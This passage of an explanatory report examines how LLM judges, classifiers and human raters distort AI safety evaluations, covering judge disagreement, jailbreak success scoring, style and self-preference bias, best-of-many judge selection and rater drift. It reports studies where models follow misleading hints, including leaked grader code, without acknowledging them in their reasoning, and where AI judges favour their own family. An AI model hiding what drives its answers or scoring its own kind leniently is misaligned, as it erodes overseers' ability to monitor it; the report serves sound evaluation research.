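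| Judges differ in overall severity | about 1% | 43.8% |
| Answers within a hazard category differ in safety | 17.9% | 20.8% |
| Judges react differently to a wording | about 1% | 12.4% |
| A wording changes the verdict on particular answers | 4.0% | under 5% |
| Unexplained variation, including between repeats | 28.5% | under 1% |

(The two figures of about 1% are not in the paper but follow from the others.)

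Two of these numbers are close to 44%, but they describe different things. Judges disagreed mostly about particular answers, and many of those disagreements cancel out in an average over 141 answers. Judge severity accounts for a tiny part of the variation in single verdicts, but it is the largest source of uncertainty in the average because a strict judge is strict on all 141 answers and there are only three judges to average over.

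Changing the wording for all the judges at once contributed less than 0.5% of that uncertainty. The five wordings were close paraphrases that kept the same rubric, so this doesn't measure the effect of changing the rubric.

Messing also analysed the single verdicts on the log-odds scale, where the share due to disagreement about particular answers rose from 44% to 87%. On that scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 91%. The 87% implies that the judges' views of particular answers had a standard deviation of 12 or 13 log-odds units, which puts most of them at nearly 0% or 100%. The higher share mainly reflects how consistently each judge repeated its own verdict on an answer, and doesn't mean that the judges disagreed about twice as many answers.

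More capable judges didn't agree more. On a set of 24 answers, disagreement about particular answers made up 24% of the variance for the original three judges and 28% for three open-weight models, but 61% for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Messing concludes that weak judges don't cause the disagreement. The evidence is thin, though, because if 6% of the 24 answers were borderline, that is only one or two, and a single contested answer could produce much of the difference.

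Disagreement between judges can still show where they are likely to be wrong. In another test, Messing had three LLM judges classify 50 responses about state institutions. Nine people had also rated these responses. The LLM verdicts always matched the human majority on the third of responses where they varied least, but only 55% of the time on the third where they varied most.

### The value of extra judges

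In Messing's tests on safety and political ideology, an ordinary standard error was 53% to 70% smaller than one that included differences between judges and wordings.

Messing then used the variance components to predict the precision of 360 other designs for the safety test. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error of the safe rate by 49%, at nine times the cost. Going up to five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

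Most of the reduction in standard error comes from adding judges rather than wordings. The published variance components imply that three judges with one wording would cut the standard error by nearly 40%, while one judge with three wordings would cut it by only about 20%. Either option would triple the cost.

### Choosing the judge that gives the best score

If developers can choose the judge, they can also take advantage of the differences. Messing simulated a developer who makes several attempts on Chatbot Arena data and publishes only the best score. The expected inflation after K attempts is

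inflation = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise, and each Z is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Messing used K = 27, the number of private Llama 4 variants that Meta reportedly tried on the site before launch. With one judge and one wording, the inflation was 56 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. A model with a 56-point lead should win about 58% of its matches. With ten attempts, the same formula gives about 43 points.

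Averaging over three judges and five wordings reduced the inflation produced by 27 attempts to 32 points, compared with 45 for human voters on the same 4,676 matches. More matches barely reduce the single judge's inflation, which Messing projects would be 41 points with 3,464 votes per model, compared with 10 for human voters and 7 for the averaged judges.

In the formula, each attempt gets a new draw of the noise. That fits a developer who can change the scoring setup between attempts, but it overstates the problem for a leaderboard that uses one fixed judge. Messing also cites a reanalysis of 37 text-labelling tasks by Baumann and colleagues, which found that a researcher who deliberately chose the LLM and its settings could have reversed the sign of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

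The rating format also matters. Terms involving the judges made up 14.5% of the variance when three judges scored political answers from 1 to 5 for conservatism, and 49.7% when they compared answers in pairs. Depending on the wording and temperature, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose answer A in 5% to 15% of pairs, GPT-4o in 22% to 34%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 55% to 71%. Some of this was a preference for a position, since the judges still chose B 66% of the time after Messing balanced the order.

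### The missing comparison between models

Messing's safety figures describe the average safe rate for answers from four models, and leave out the rater-by-model interaction needed to compare those models.

In the safety test, the analysis counts any such interaction as part of the judges' disagreement about particular answers. If GPT-4o was harsher towards Grok's answers, for example, the analysis would record this as many separate disagreements. The formula for predicting other designs then wrongly assumes that adding answers would average these disagreements out.

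All three judges rated all four models, so the data could in principle separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the model. But there were only about 35 answers per model. At a 94% safe rate, a judge would call about two of each model's answers unsafe, which is too few for a useful estimate.

### Three classifiers for one set of reasoning traces

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers hope to catch bad behaviour by reading it. This works best if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it reveals what influenced the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared classifiers on enough models to show that the effect of changing the classifier depends on the model being evaluated.

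Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's suggestion of a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Three classifiers then decided whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint:

- A word search looked for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested". It rated 74.4% of the traces faithful.
- A pipeline accepted every match from the word search and sent the remaining traces to three LLMs for a majority vote. It rated 82.6% faithful.
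- Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. It rated 69.7% faithful.

The pipeline's faithfulness rate can't be lower than the word search's, because the pipeline sends the LLMs only the traces that the word search didn't match. About nine in ten of the pipeline's "faithful" verdicts came from the word search alone.

| Model | Word search | Pipeline | Sonnet 4 | Pipeline minus Sonnet 4 |
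|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% | +30.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% | +7.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% | +20.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% | −9.1 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% | −2.6 |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% | +12.9 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models for faithfulness when the pipeline scores them and seventh when Sonnet 4 does, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. Qwen's faithfulness score is 27 points higher than OLMo's under the pipeline but 13 points lower under Sonnet 4.

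Of the 66 pairs of models, 15 change order between these two classifiers, and 11 of those 15 involve Qwen3.5-27B or OLMo-3.1-32B. No pair more than 27 points apart under the pipeline changes order, and Seed-1.6-Flash comes last under all three classifiers.

Young's results for the 12 models give a rough estimate of the model×rater interaction. Rates averaged 12 points higher under the pipeline than under Sonnet 4, but the standard deviation of this difference across models was 11 points. That implies a standard deviation of about 8 points for the interaction, compared with 3 points in the earlier worked example. With one classifier, the standard error of a difference between two models would then be at least 11 points, however many traces it classified.

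This estimate is rough because it comes from only two classifiers, and it may not apply to every kind of hint. Each model's traces come from the questions where it followed the hint, so some models may have more traces of a kind that the classifiers disagree about.

### Mentioning a hint or relying on it

Some of the disagreement comes from the classifiers testing for different things, rather than from rater error. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, then says that its own analysis also leads to B. The word search counts this as faithful because the reasoning mentions the hint, but Sonnet 4 tends to label it unfaithful because the reasoning presents the answer as the model's own conclusion.

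Young considers both readings defensible. The first is enough for knowing that the model noticed the hint, but finding the real reason for the answer requires the second, especially here, because every model in the data had switched to the hinted answer.

The disagreement varied a lot by type of hint.

| Type of hint | Pipeline | Sonnet 4 | Only pipeline says faithful | Only Sonnet 4 says faithful | Kappa |
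|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (someone suggests the answer) | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Consistency (the model supposedly gave it before) | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Metadata (data attached to the question) | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| Unethical (improperly obtained answer) | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |
| Grader (leaked scoring code) | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |

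The sycophancy results are consistent with the classifiers' different definitions of acknowledgment. Nearly every trace mentioned the suggestion, but the classifiers disagreed about whether a mention was enough to count. A sycophancy study could therefore report that these models acknowledge such hints almost always or only about half the time, depending on the classifier.

But the definitions can't explain all of the disagreement. Reasoning can't acknowledge relying on a hint without referring to it in some way, so for each of the 722 traces (7% of the total) that only Sonnet 4 called faithful, either the pipeline missed a reference or Sonnet 4 misread the trace. In one example with a metadata hint, Sonnet 4 accepted a vague phrase about the "expected format" as a reference to the hint. There may be more errors among the 2,046 traces that only the pipeline called faithful.

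For grader hints, the classifiers disagreed on 543 of 2,829 traces (19%), but their two rates are only 2.9 points apart because the disagreements ran in both directions and nearly cancelled. A single model's rate could still change a lot between classifiers if most of the disagreements on its traces ran in one direction.

Young had no human labels to show which verdicts were right. The study also changed the definition and the classifier together. To separate their effects, a researcher could have one LLM apply both definitions and several LLMs apply the same definition.

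The choice of classifier also makes published figures hard to compare. Young notes that Chen and colleagues reported a 39% acknowledgment rate for DeepSeek-R1, far below the 74.8% and 94.8% in the table. The prompts and the model version also differed, so the classifiers may not explain the whole gap.

### Judges and jailbreak rankings

Judges also disagree about which jailbreaks succeed. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 49 models against 19 attacks using PandaGuard, their framework for jailbreak tests. They compared a refusal-matching rule with three LLM judges given the same instructions (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B). The rule gave higher attack success rates in every harm category and for every attack and defence. Its agreement with the LLM judges was low, with a kappa between 0.07 and 0.13.

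A difference in severity alone could produce kappas this low, even though they suggest almost random agreement. Suppose an LLM judge counts 5% of responses as successful attacks and the rule counts 50%, including all those the LLM judge counted. Kappa would be only 0.10. A similar gap in severity is plausible in PandaGuard, because an attack succeeds only if the LLM judge gives the maximum score of 10, while the rule counts any response without a refusal phrase. The kappas therefore don't show whether the rule would rank the models differently.

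The LLM judges agreed moderately with one another. GPT-4o was stricter than the other two, particularly on expert advice and government decision-making. The judges disagreed more on malware and economic harm than on sexual content and harassment. Changing the judge could therefore affect a model's score more if the model fails mostly on malware prompts than if it fails mostly on sexual content.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether the effect of changing judges depends on the model. They compared two widely used judges, HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT's fine-tuned Gemma model, on 5,269,564 responses and found biases of up to 24% for particular models and up to 25% for particular attacks.

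Those are the largest biases, but they appeared even among four models built from the same base model, Mistral 7B. In studies that compare a model before and after safety training, a judge may therefore treat the two versions differently even though they share an origin.

Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite attack success rates that Andriushchenko and colleagues reported for two Claude models.

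| Judge | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Haiku minus Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 24% | 40% | −16 points |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 36% | +28 points |

Haiku looks 16 points safer than Sonnet under the rule but 28 points less safe under the ChatGPT judge. Beyer and colleagues list the study among those that used only 50 prompts. With so few, the 16-point gap could easily be chance, though the 28-point gap probably isn't. If the rule and the ChatGPT judge rated the same 50 responses from each model, the ChatGPT judge counted 20 more successes than the rule for Haiku and two fewer for Sonnet, so the difference between them can't just be that one is stricter.

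A judge can also hide differences between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test of the attack PAP-top5 in which a string-matching judge found no successes on any model. Another judge, BABYBLUE, gave success rates as high as 43%, even for GPT models.

### Which shifts cancel in a comparison?

A safety effect stays the same under a new judge if every model's rate moves by the same number of percentage points. The table separates this shared shift from the part of the change that differs between models.

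| Study and judges | Shared shift | Shift that differs between models |
|---|---|---|
| Messing: three LLM judges | Severity, 43.8% of the uncertainty in the safe rate | Not estimated |
| Shen and colleagues: LLM judges and a rule | Higher rates under the rule | Can't be determined from kappa |
| Young: pipeline and Sonnet 4 | 12 points on average | Standard deviation of 11 points; 15 of 66 pairs reverse |
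| Beyer and colleagues: HarmBench and StrongREJECT | Cancels in a comparison | Up to 24% |
| Chouldechova and colleagues: rule and ChatGPT | 18 points on average | Haiku rises 40 points, Sonnet falls 4; order reverses |
| Chouldechova and colleagues: string matching and BABYBLUE | No successes under string matching | Any differences hidden by string matching |

Even if switching judges shifts every model's score by the same number of points, it can change the relative difference between models. Suppose one judge gives models A and B attack success rates of 5% and 10%, and another gives them 15% and 20%. The difference is 5 points under both judges, but B's rate is twice A's under the first judge and only a third higher under the second.

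All three comparisons with evidence about individual models found that changing the judge shifted different models' results by different amounts. They probably overstate how large these differences usually are, since researchers looking for unreliable judges are more likely to report striking disagreements. Two of them also compared an LLM judge with a simple rule or a pipeline built mainly on such a rule. Switching between two LLM judges that apply the same detailed rubric might shift models' results by more similar amounts.

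Evaluators can check this cheaply for their own results. Running Sonnet 4 on all 10,276 of Young's traces cost $48.99, or about half a cent each. If a second judge changes both models' rates by about the same amount, the difference between the models doesn't depend much on which judge the evaluator uses. If the changes are unequal, people need to read the responses on which the judges disagree, because the rates alone can't show which judge is right.

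## When do rater errors inflate a safety effect, and when do they hide one?

Which judge's gap is closer to the truth depends on each judge's sensitivity and specificity, and on whether these are the same for both models.

### Equal errors shrink the effect

The responses a rater flags are a mixture of unsafe ones caught and safe ones flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

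Suppose 10% of model A's responses and 5% of model B's are truly unsafe, and a rater has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 for both models. The rater correctly flags 8% of model A's responses and wrongly flags another 4.5%, for a total of 12.5%. For model B, the rater correctly flags 4% and wrongly flags 4.75%, for a total of 8.75%. The measured difference is therefore 3.75 percentage points instead of 5, and the measured ratio is 1.43 instead of 2.

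Subtracting B's formula from A's gives the general result:

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

The multiplier is 0.75 here, compared with 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one who flags responses at random. As long as it is positive and the error rates are the same for both models, rater error can't create a gap between two equally safe models or reverse a real one, except by chance. But it can easily hide a real gap. In this example, the evaluator would need nearly two and a half times as many prompts as with a perfect rater to detect the difference.

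Misses and false alarms affect the ratio of unsafe rates differently. Suppose the true rates are 10% and 5%, and a rater never flags a safe response but catches only half of the unsafe ones. The flagged rates are then 5% and 2.5%, so the difference halves but the ratio is still 2. False alarms shrink both the difference and the ratio.

The LLM judge in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 responses, and 13 of its 14 errors were unsafe responses that it passed. The researchers drew half of the sample from responses the judge had flagged and half from those it had passed, so 13% of the passed responses were unsafe. If a judge with these error rates passed 90% of all responses in a study, it would miss more unsafe responses than it caught (11.7% of all responses against 9.9%), despite its 93% agreement on the evenly split sample.

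### Random error in scores

When raters give scores, random errors can go in either direction, so they average out over many responses and leave the raw gap between two models unchanged. Errors in yes/no ratings can't average out this way, because the only possible error on a safe response is to flag it.

Random errors in scores do shrink the standardized difference:

observed standardized difference = true standardized difference × √reliability

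This is because the square root of reliability is the true standard deviation divided by the observed one.

In the earlier example of two well-trained models, true harm had a variance of 0.25 and a single rating had a reliability of 0.25. If those models differ by a quarter of a point, the true standardized difference is 0.5, but an evaluator with one rater will report 0.25. An evaluator who averages three raters with independent errors will report about 0.35. Both would find the same raw gap on average, and their standardized effects differ only because one used more raters.

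The raw gap can still shrink if a rater barely uses the scale, like the psychiatrist who gave nearly every response the same score for boundaries.

### Unequal errors can inflate, hide or reverse it

In the next table, the true rates are still 10% and 5%, and the rater's sensitivity and specificity on model A are still 0.80 and 0.95. The rater's error rates on model B vary.

| Sensitivity and specificity on model B | A flagged | B flagged | A minus B |
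|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.95, as on A | 12.5% | 8.75% | 3.75 points |
| 0.80 and 0.90 | 12.5% | 13.5% | −1 point |
| 0.50 and 0.99 | 12.5% | 3.45% | 9.05 points |

In the second row, B often discusses dangerous topics in a harmless way. The rater makes twice as many false alarms on it, which makes the safer model look less safe. In the last row, B's cautious tone reassures the rater, who misses half of B's unsafe responses and passes nearly all of its safe ones. This makes the observed gap almost double the true one.

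When harm is rare, a difference in specificity distorts the measured effect more than an equal difference in sensitivity, because specificity applies to the harmless responses, which are much more numerous. In the last row, sensitivity is 30 points lower on B than on A, which lowers B's flagged rate by 1.5 points. Specificity is only 4 points higher on B, but that lowers the rate by 3.8 points. If sensitivity were 0.80 on both models and specificity were 4 points lower on B than on A, the observed effect would disappear. An evaluator with limited time should therefore first check whether the rater has a higher false alarm rate on one model than on the other.

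### Judges respond to style

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested whether superficial wording affects LLM judges. Eleven judges compared the safety of paired responses to 576 prompts on subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. In one test, the responses were identical except that one began with an apology and a statement that the chatbot couldn't answer, before answering anyway. The right verdict was a tie, but the apology shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. GPT-4 Turbo almost always preferred the apologetic version, while Command R leaned against it by 49%.

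The 98% figure overstates how much an apology would affect a comparison of models, because the apology was the only difference between the two responses. In a more realistic test, the researchers added the apology to every response from one of two models. This raised that model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and lowered it by 8 points with Command R. A 15-point change is still larger than many reported safety effects. Judges that agreed more with people were not consistently less affected by such wording, and panels of judges reduced the problem but did not remove it.

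In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) measured how style affects both kinds of error. They took 100 responses that people had already labelled, half of them unsafe, and had an LLM rewrite each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. Human labels of the rewritten versions matched the original labels at least 99% of the time, but the HarmBench classifier's false negative rate rose from 0.12 to 0.36 on the stories.

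Its false positive rate also fell, from 0.22 to 0.14. The table applies the error rates of all four judges in the study to two hypothetical models. Both are unsafe 10% of the time, but one writes its answers as stories.

| Judge | Original style flagged | Story style flagged | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 28.6% | 19.0% | −9.6 points |
| ShieldGemma | 14.0% | 6.6% | −7.4 points |
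| WildGuard | 20.6% | 14.2% | −6.4 points |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.4% | 26.0% | +5.6 points |

Two equally safe models would appear to differ by 6 to 10 points, and Llama Guard would rank them in the opposite order from the others. For the HarmBench classifier, 7.2 of the 9.6 points come from the drop in false positives and 2.4 from the extra misses. These figures are rough because each false positive rate comes from only 50 safe responses. Llama Guard's reversal depends on three of those responses.

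Newer judges may raise fewer false alarms but still miss much the same harms. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tested judges on ten harmful responses that an automatic judge had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught one, the same one an older judge had caught. On less clear-cut responses, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of 9 harmful ones and flagged 26% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4o mini flagged 58% of the harmless ones.

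A first check for differential error is to calculate agreement between two judges separately for each model. In *Beyond Creed* (2026), two LLM judges had a kappa of 0.81 on responses from a Llama model, 0.72 on Gemma and 0.58 on Qwen. At least one judge may have made more errors on Qwen's responses, although kappa would also differ if the models complied with harmful requests at different rates. Comparing a judge with human labels is a better check. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared its judge with a human annotator on English, Chinese and mixed-language responses, and found similar agreement on all three. This makes it less likely that judge errors on Chinese produced the differences between languages.

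### Do judges favour their own family?

A judge might also be more lenient towards models from its own developer. This is hard to measure, because a judge that gives its own outputs high scores may simply be right about them. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human ratings as a reference:

judge's score = leniency + slope × human score + self-bias + family bias + error

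Leniency affects a judge's scores for every model, self-bias affects only its scores for its own outputs, and family bias affects only its scores for related models. In a study of nine judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own outputs higher than the human ratings justified, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower. The researchers avoided potentially harmful prompts, so these results are not direct evidence about safety ratings.

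Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show that comparing a judge's support for its own model family with its support for other families can give a misleading estimate of bias. They had models from four families judge pairs of answers to general prompts. By this measure, the Qwen judge favoured Qwen answers by 16 percentage points, while the Yi judge did not favour Yi answers. But Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, so this measure mixed bias with quality. When the researchers instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 points, and the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Judges also found their own family's text more predictable, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated bias by 61%.

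*aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) measured self-preference in safety ratings. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote 3,000 messages in conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching, and a model from each company scored all of them from 0 to 5. The Gemini judge scored Gemini's messages 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did. The GPT and Claude judges each scored their own family's messages about 0.12 points lower than the other two judges did, so Keeman and Keeman conclude that only Gemini favours itself.

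That comparison doesn't separate self-preference from general leniency. Gemini was the most lenient judge overall, averaging 4.56, compared with 4.05 for GPT and 3.67 for Claude. If all these averages use the same composite score, they imply the following differences from the other two judges.

| Judge | On its own family's messages | On the other families' messages | Relative preference for its own |
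|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +0.99 | +0.56 | about +0.4 |
| GPT | −0.12 | −0.04 | about −0.1 |
| Claude | −0.12 | −0.89 | about +0.8 |

By this measure, Claude has the largest preference for its own family, because it scores other families' messages much more harshly. The gap between Claude's and Gemini's messages would be about 1.1 points wider with Claude as the judge than with Gemini.

This doesn't prove that the Claude judge is biased. Much of its relative preference comes from the low scores it gave Gemini's messages, and those scores may be accurate. On crisis handling, a psychologist's ratings were much closer to Claude's ratings than to Gemini's, but that comparison covers only about 11 messages. Settling the question would require human ratings of messages from all three families.

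To check for self-preference, *MHSafeEval* also reran its ratings of counselling responses with a Gemini judge, which agreed with the original GPT judge on 60% of GPT-3.5's responses and 62% of Gemini 2.5's. It concludes that there is no sign of self-preference. But agreement rates can't rule it out, because if each judge were lenient with its own model family and strict with the other, agreement would fall on both. The study would need to show which judge was more lenient in each disagreement.

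*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on child safety with a panel of three LLM judges, in which Claude Opus 4.6 had 70% of the weight. Failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4, a gap too large for a modest bias towards Claude to explain. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2 had failure rates between 31.9% and 33.6%, so a small bias could change their order.

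Hiding the models' names is unlikely to stop AI judges from favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and hiding the names reduced this bias by only about 8%. Judges seem to respond to something in the text itself. A judge from a company whose models aren't in the comparison avoids direct self-preference, but it could still prefer one model's style.

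### Are safety judges no better than chance?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges perform close to chance when they evaluate jailbreaks. The researchers collected responses from four open-weight models under five types of attack, and people labelled 6,642 of them for harm. Four safety judges then rated a sample of 2,746, chosen so that half were harmful.

Accuracy varied with the model as well as the attack. When harmful requests were made directly, the HarmBench classifier correctly labeled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the multiplier in the shrinkage formula is −0.10 for Llama and 0.16 for Gemma. On responses like these, the classifier would make a real difference between two versions of Llama look much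 smaller and point the wrong way, and would hide most of a difference between two versions of Gemma.

The paper then multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, this adjustment moved the attack with the highest success rate to the lowest.

That attack can try each request up to 10,000 times, and it counts as successful if the judge flags any response. If all N responses are harmless and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

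1 − specificity^N

With a specificity of 99.9%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1% for 10 responses, 63% for 1,000 and almost 100% for 10,000. If an attack counts as successful when any response is flagged, rare false alarms can therefore account for its entire success rate.

The paper's figures conflict. It gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442, but its two batches of 2,370 and 4,272 add up to 6,642. It also describes 1,437 responses as harmful and gives their share as 78%, although 1,437 is 22% of the total. The lower percentage must be right if, as the paper also says, each of the five harm levels has fewer responses than the milder level before it, because the top three levels, which count as harmful, then can't contain more than 60% of the responses.

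The choice of responses also makes the judges look less accurate than they would be in ordinary use. People labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This excluded the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right, but kept the safe responses that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. Suppose a study produces 1,000 responses and the first judge flags 100, of which 50 are harmful. A second judge catches 40 of those 50 and correctly passes 15 of the 50 harmless ones, so it is right about 55% of the labelled responses. If it also correctly passes the other 900, which are all harmless, it is right about 95.5% of the full set. The near-chance result therefore reflects accuracy on flagged responses, and is compatible with the high accuracy that other studies report.

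The success rate can still be wrong when accuracy on the full set is high. In this example, 35 of the 75 responses that the second judge flags are harmless. The real labels also suggest that false alarms were common. If the 22% figure is correct, nearly four in five of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged were harmless, even though the human labellers counted partial compliance as harmful.

The new ranking of attacks is less certain, because the correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the harmful responses that the judge missed. Suppose attack X has a corrected success rate of 20% and attack Y has 24%. If the judge caught only half of the harmful responses to X but all of those to Y, the true rates would be 40% and 24%, and the order would reverse again. The researchers couldn't estimate how many harmful responses were missed, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT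 judged harmless.

The correction can also be too severe for an attack that produces several flagged responses to one request. At a precision of 20%, a single flagged response is probably a false alarm, but the chance that at least one of ten is harmful is 89% if they are independent. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

### Choosing the judge after seeing the results

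An evaluator can also inflate an effect by trying several judges and reporting the most favourable result. In the earlier worked example, raters' leanings towards particular models had a standard deviation of 3 points. If two models are equally safe, one judge will typically find a gap of about 4 points in either direction, even with unlimited prompts. A developer who reports the most favourable gap from five judges can expect an advantage of 4.9 points, or 6.5 points with ten judges. The advantage would be smaller if the judges shared errors. Messing's best-of-ten simulation shows the same kind of inflation on a leaderboard.

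In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often the choice of LLM changes a study's conclusion. They had 18 LLMs label texts for 37 social science tasks, such as identifying hate speech or political views, using several wordings of the instructions. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with human labels and once with each set of LLM labels. A conclusion counted as wrong if the LLM labels created a significant difference, missed one or reversed its direction.

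About 31% of conclusions based on the best models' labels were wrong. That figure gives equal weight to comparisons with and without a true difference, so it is the error rate to expect if half of the tested differences are real. With small models, about half of the conclusions were wrong. Missed differences were more common than false ones, as one would expect if many labelling errors were similar in both groups. Even when researchers using LLM labels would correctly find a significant difference, their estimate of its size would be off by 41% to 77% on average.

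These are not comparisons of AI models, and some of the errors involve results near the threshold for significance, where the LLM and human labels led to different conclusions almost 70% of the time. A new sample of texts could also have changed many of those results. On the other hand, Baumann and colleagues left out texts on which the human labellers disagreed, and safety evaluations often contain many such texts.

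Deliberately choosing the model and instructions could produce a wrong result much more often. At least one combination produced a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true difference, and at least one hid the difference for 98.1% of those with a true one. These figures include small models that a careful researcher might not use, but readers who see only the chosen combination can't tell how many others the researcher tried.

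Selection can also happen in good faith. A developer may read the flagged responses only when a new model looks less safe than the old one, then replace the judge after finding false alarms. Even if each replacement is an improvement, the published results would still favour new models.

Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose their judges' weights and the cutoff for failure by how well the verdicts matched human labels, rather than by how the models scored. On separate responses, the panel agreed with parents (kappa 0.55) about as well as parents agreed with one another (kappa 0.52). Choosing a judge this way before seeing the models' results prevents an evaluator from picking whichever judge gives the most favourable results. But overall agreement can't show whether the chosen judge makes more errors on one model than on another.

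## Do raters apply the same standard later?

Even if an evaluator chooses the raters before seeing any results, those raters may not apply the same standard six months later. Their ratings can vary randomly from one occasion to the next, or drift as the raters become stricter or more lenient over time.

Random inconsistency mostly adds noise. Suppose a rater rates the same responses twice and changes the verdict on 4% of them, half from "unsafe" to "safe" and half the other way. The share flagged as unsafe stays the same, so two equally safe models still look equally safe, apart from chance. Drift in the rater's standard changes that share, and rating more responses doesn't correct it.

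### An improvement that no model made

Suppose an old model and a new model are equally safe. Raters flag 12% of the old model's responses in spring. By autumn they have become 3 percentage points more lenient, so they flag 9% of the new model's responses.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Rated in spring | 12% | Not yet built |
| Rated in autumn | 9%, if anyone checks | 9% |

The developer compares 12% with 9% and reports a 3-point improvement. That comparison is the sum of two differences:

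new in autumn − old in spring = (new in autumn − old in autumn) + (old in autumn − old in spring)

The first bracket is the safety effect, which is zero here, and the second is the drift, which is −3 points. The developer can't separate the two effects without rating the old model's responses again.

The false improvement has a z value of 1.5 with 500 independent responses from each model. With 5,000, the z value rises to 4.9 and the improvement looks significant.

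If the same raters judge both models in the same week, any overall shift in how strict they are affects both models and cancels out. It may not cancel out when the models are rated at different times, as happens whenever a developer compares a new release with old published ratings. Claude Fable 5's harmless rate rose 1.03 points between July and September, even though the model stayed the same.

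### Drift among examiners

Examination boards have studied drift in examiners' standards for decades, because a student's grade shouldn't depend on the day someone marks the paper. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) describes a study by Congdon and McQueen in which 16 trained examiners marked writing over seven days and, at the end, marked the first day's scripts again. Ten of the 16 were significantly harsher or more lenient on the last day than on the first.

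Individual raters can drift without changing the panel's average. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) followed raters of an examination essay over five periods and found that they drifted towards the mean. If strict raters become more lenient and lenient raters become stricter, the panel's average may hardly change.

A larger panel also reduces drift in the average flag rate if the raters drift independently. If each rater's flag rate drifts with a standard deviation of 6 points, the average of four raters drifts with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the average of 16 with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A larger panel doesn't reduce drift that all the raters share, for example because a supervisor has told them to be less strict.

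*Changes in the severity of marking* (2009), a report for England's National Assessment Agency, measured average drift by comparing markers' scores for pupils' writing with marks that an expert panel had agreed. Most changes were not statistically significant. On the shorter writing task, though, experienced markers started 0.4 of a mark too strict and became a quarter of a mark more lenient by the fifth check. New markers started 0.9 of a mark too strict and became half a mark more lenient.

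Those markers became more accurate over time, which would still bias a before-and-after comparison. If safety raters learn to stop flagging harmless responses, the next model they rate will look safer than the last. The markers also knew that someone was checking their work and they could lose the job for poor marking, so unmonitored raters might drift more.

Over longer periods, the evidence conflicts. Meadows and Billington cite a ten-year study that found most judges consistent. They also cite a study of oral examinations in a health profession, in which about 20% of raters changed a great deal between years. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed raters of a national writing examination from 2002 to 2014. It found that individual raters were not stable, so their severity at one examination was hard to predict from their severity at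 the previous one.

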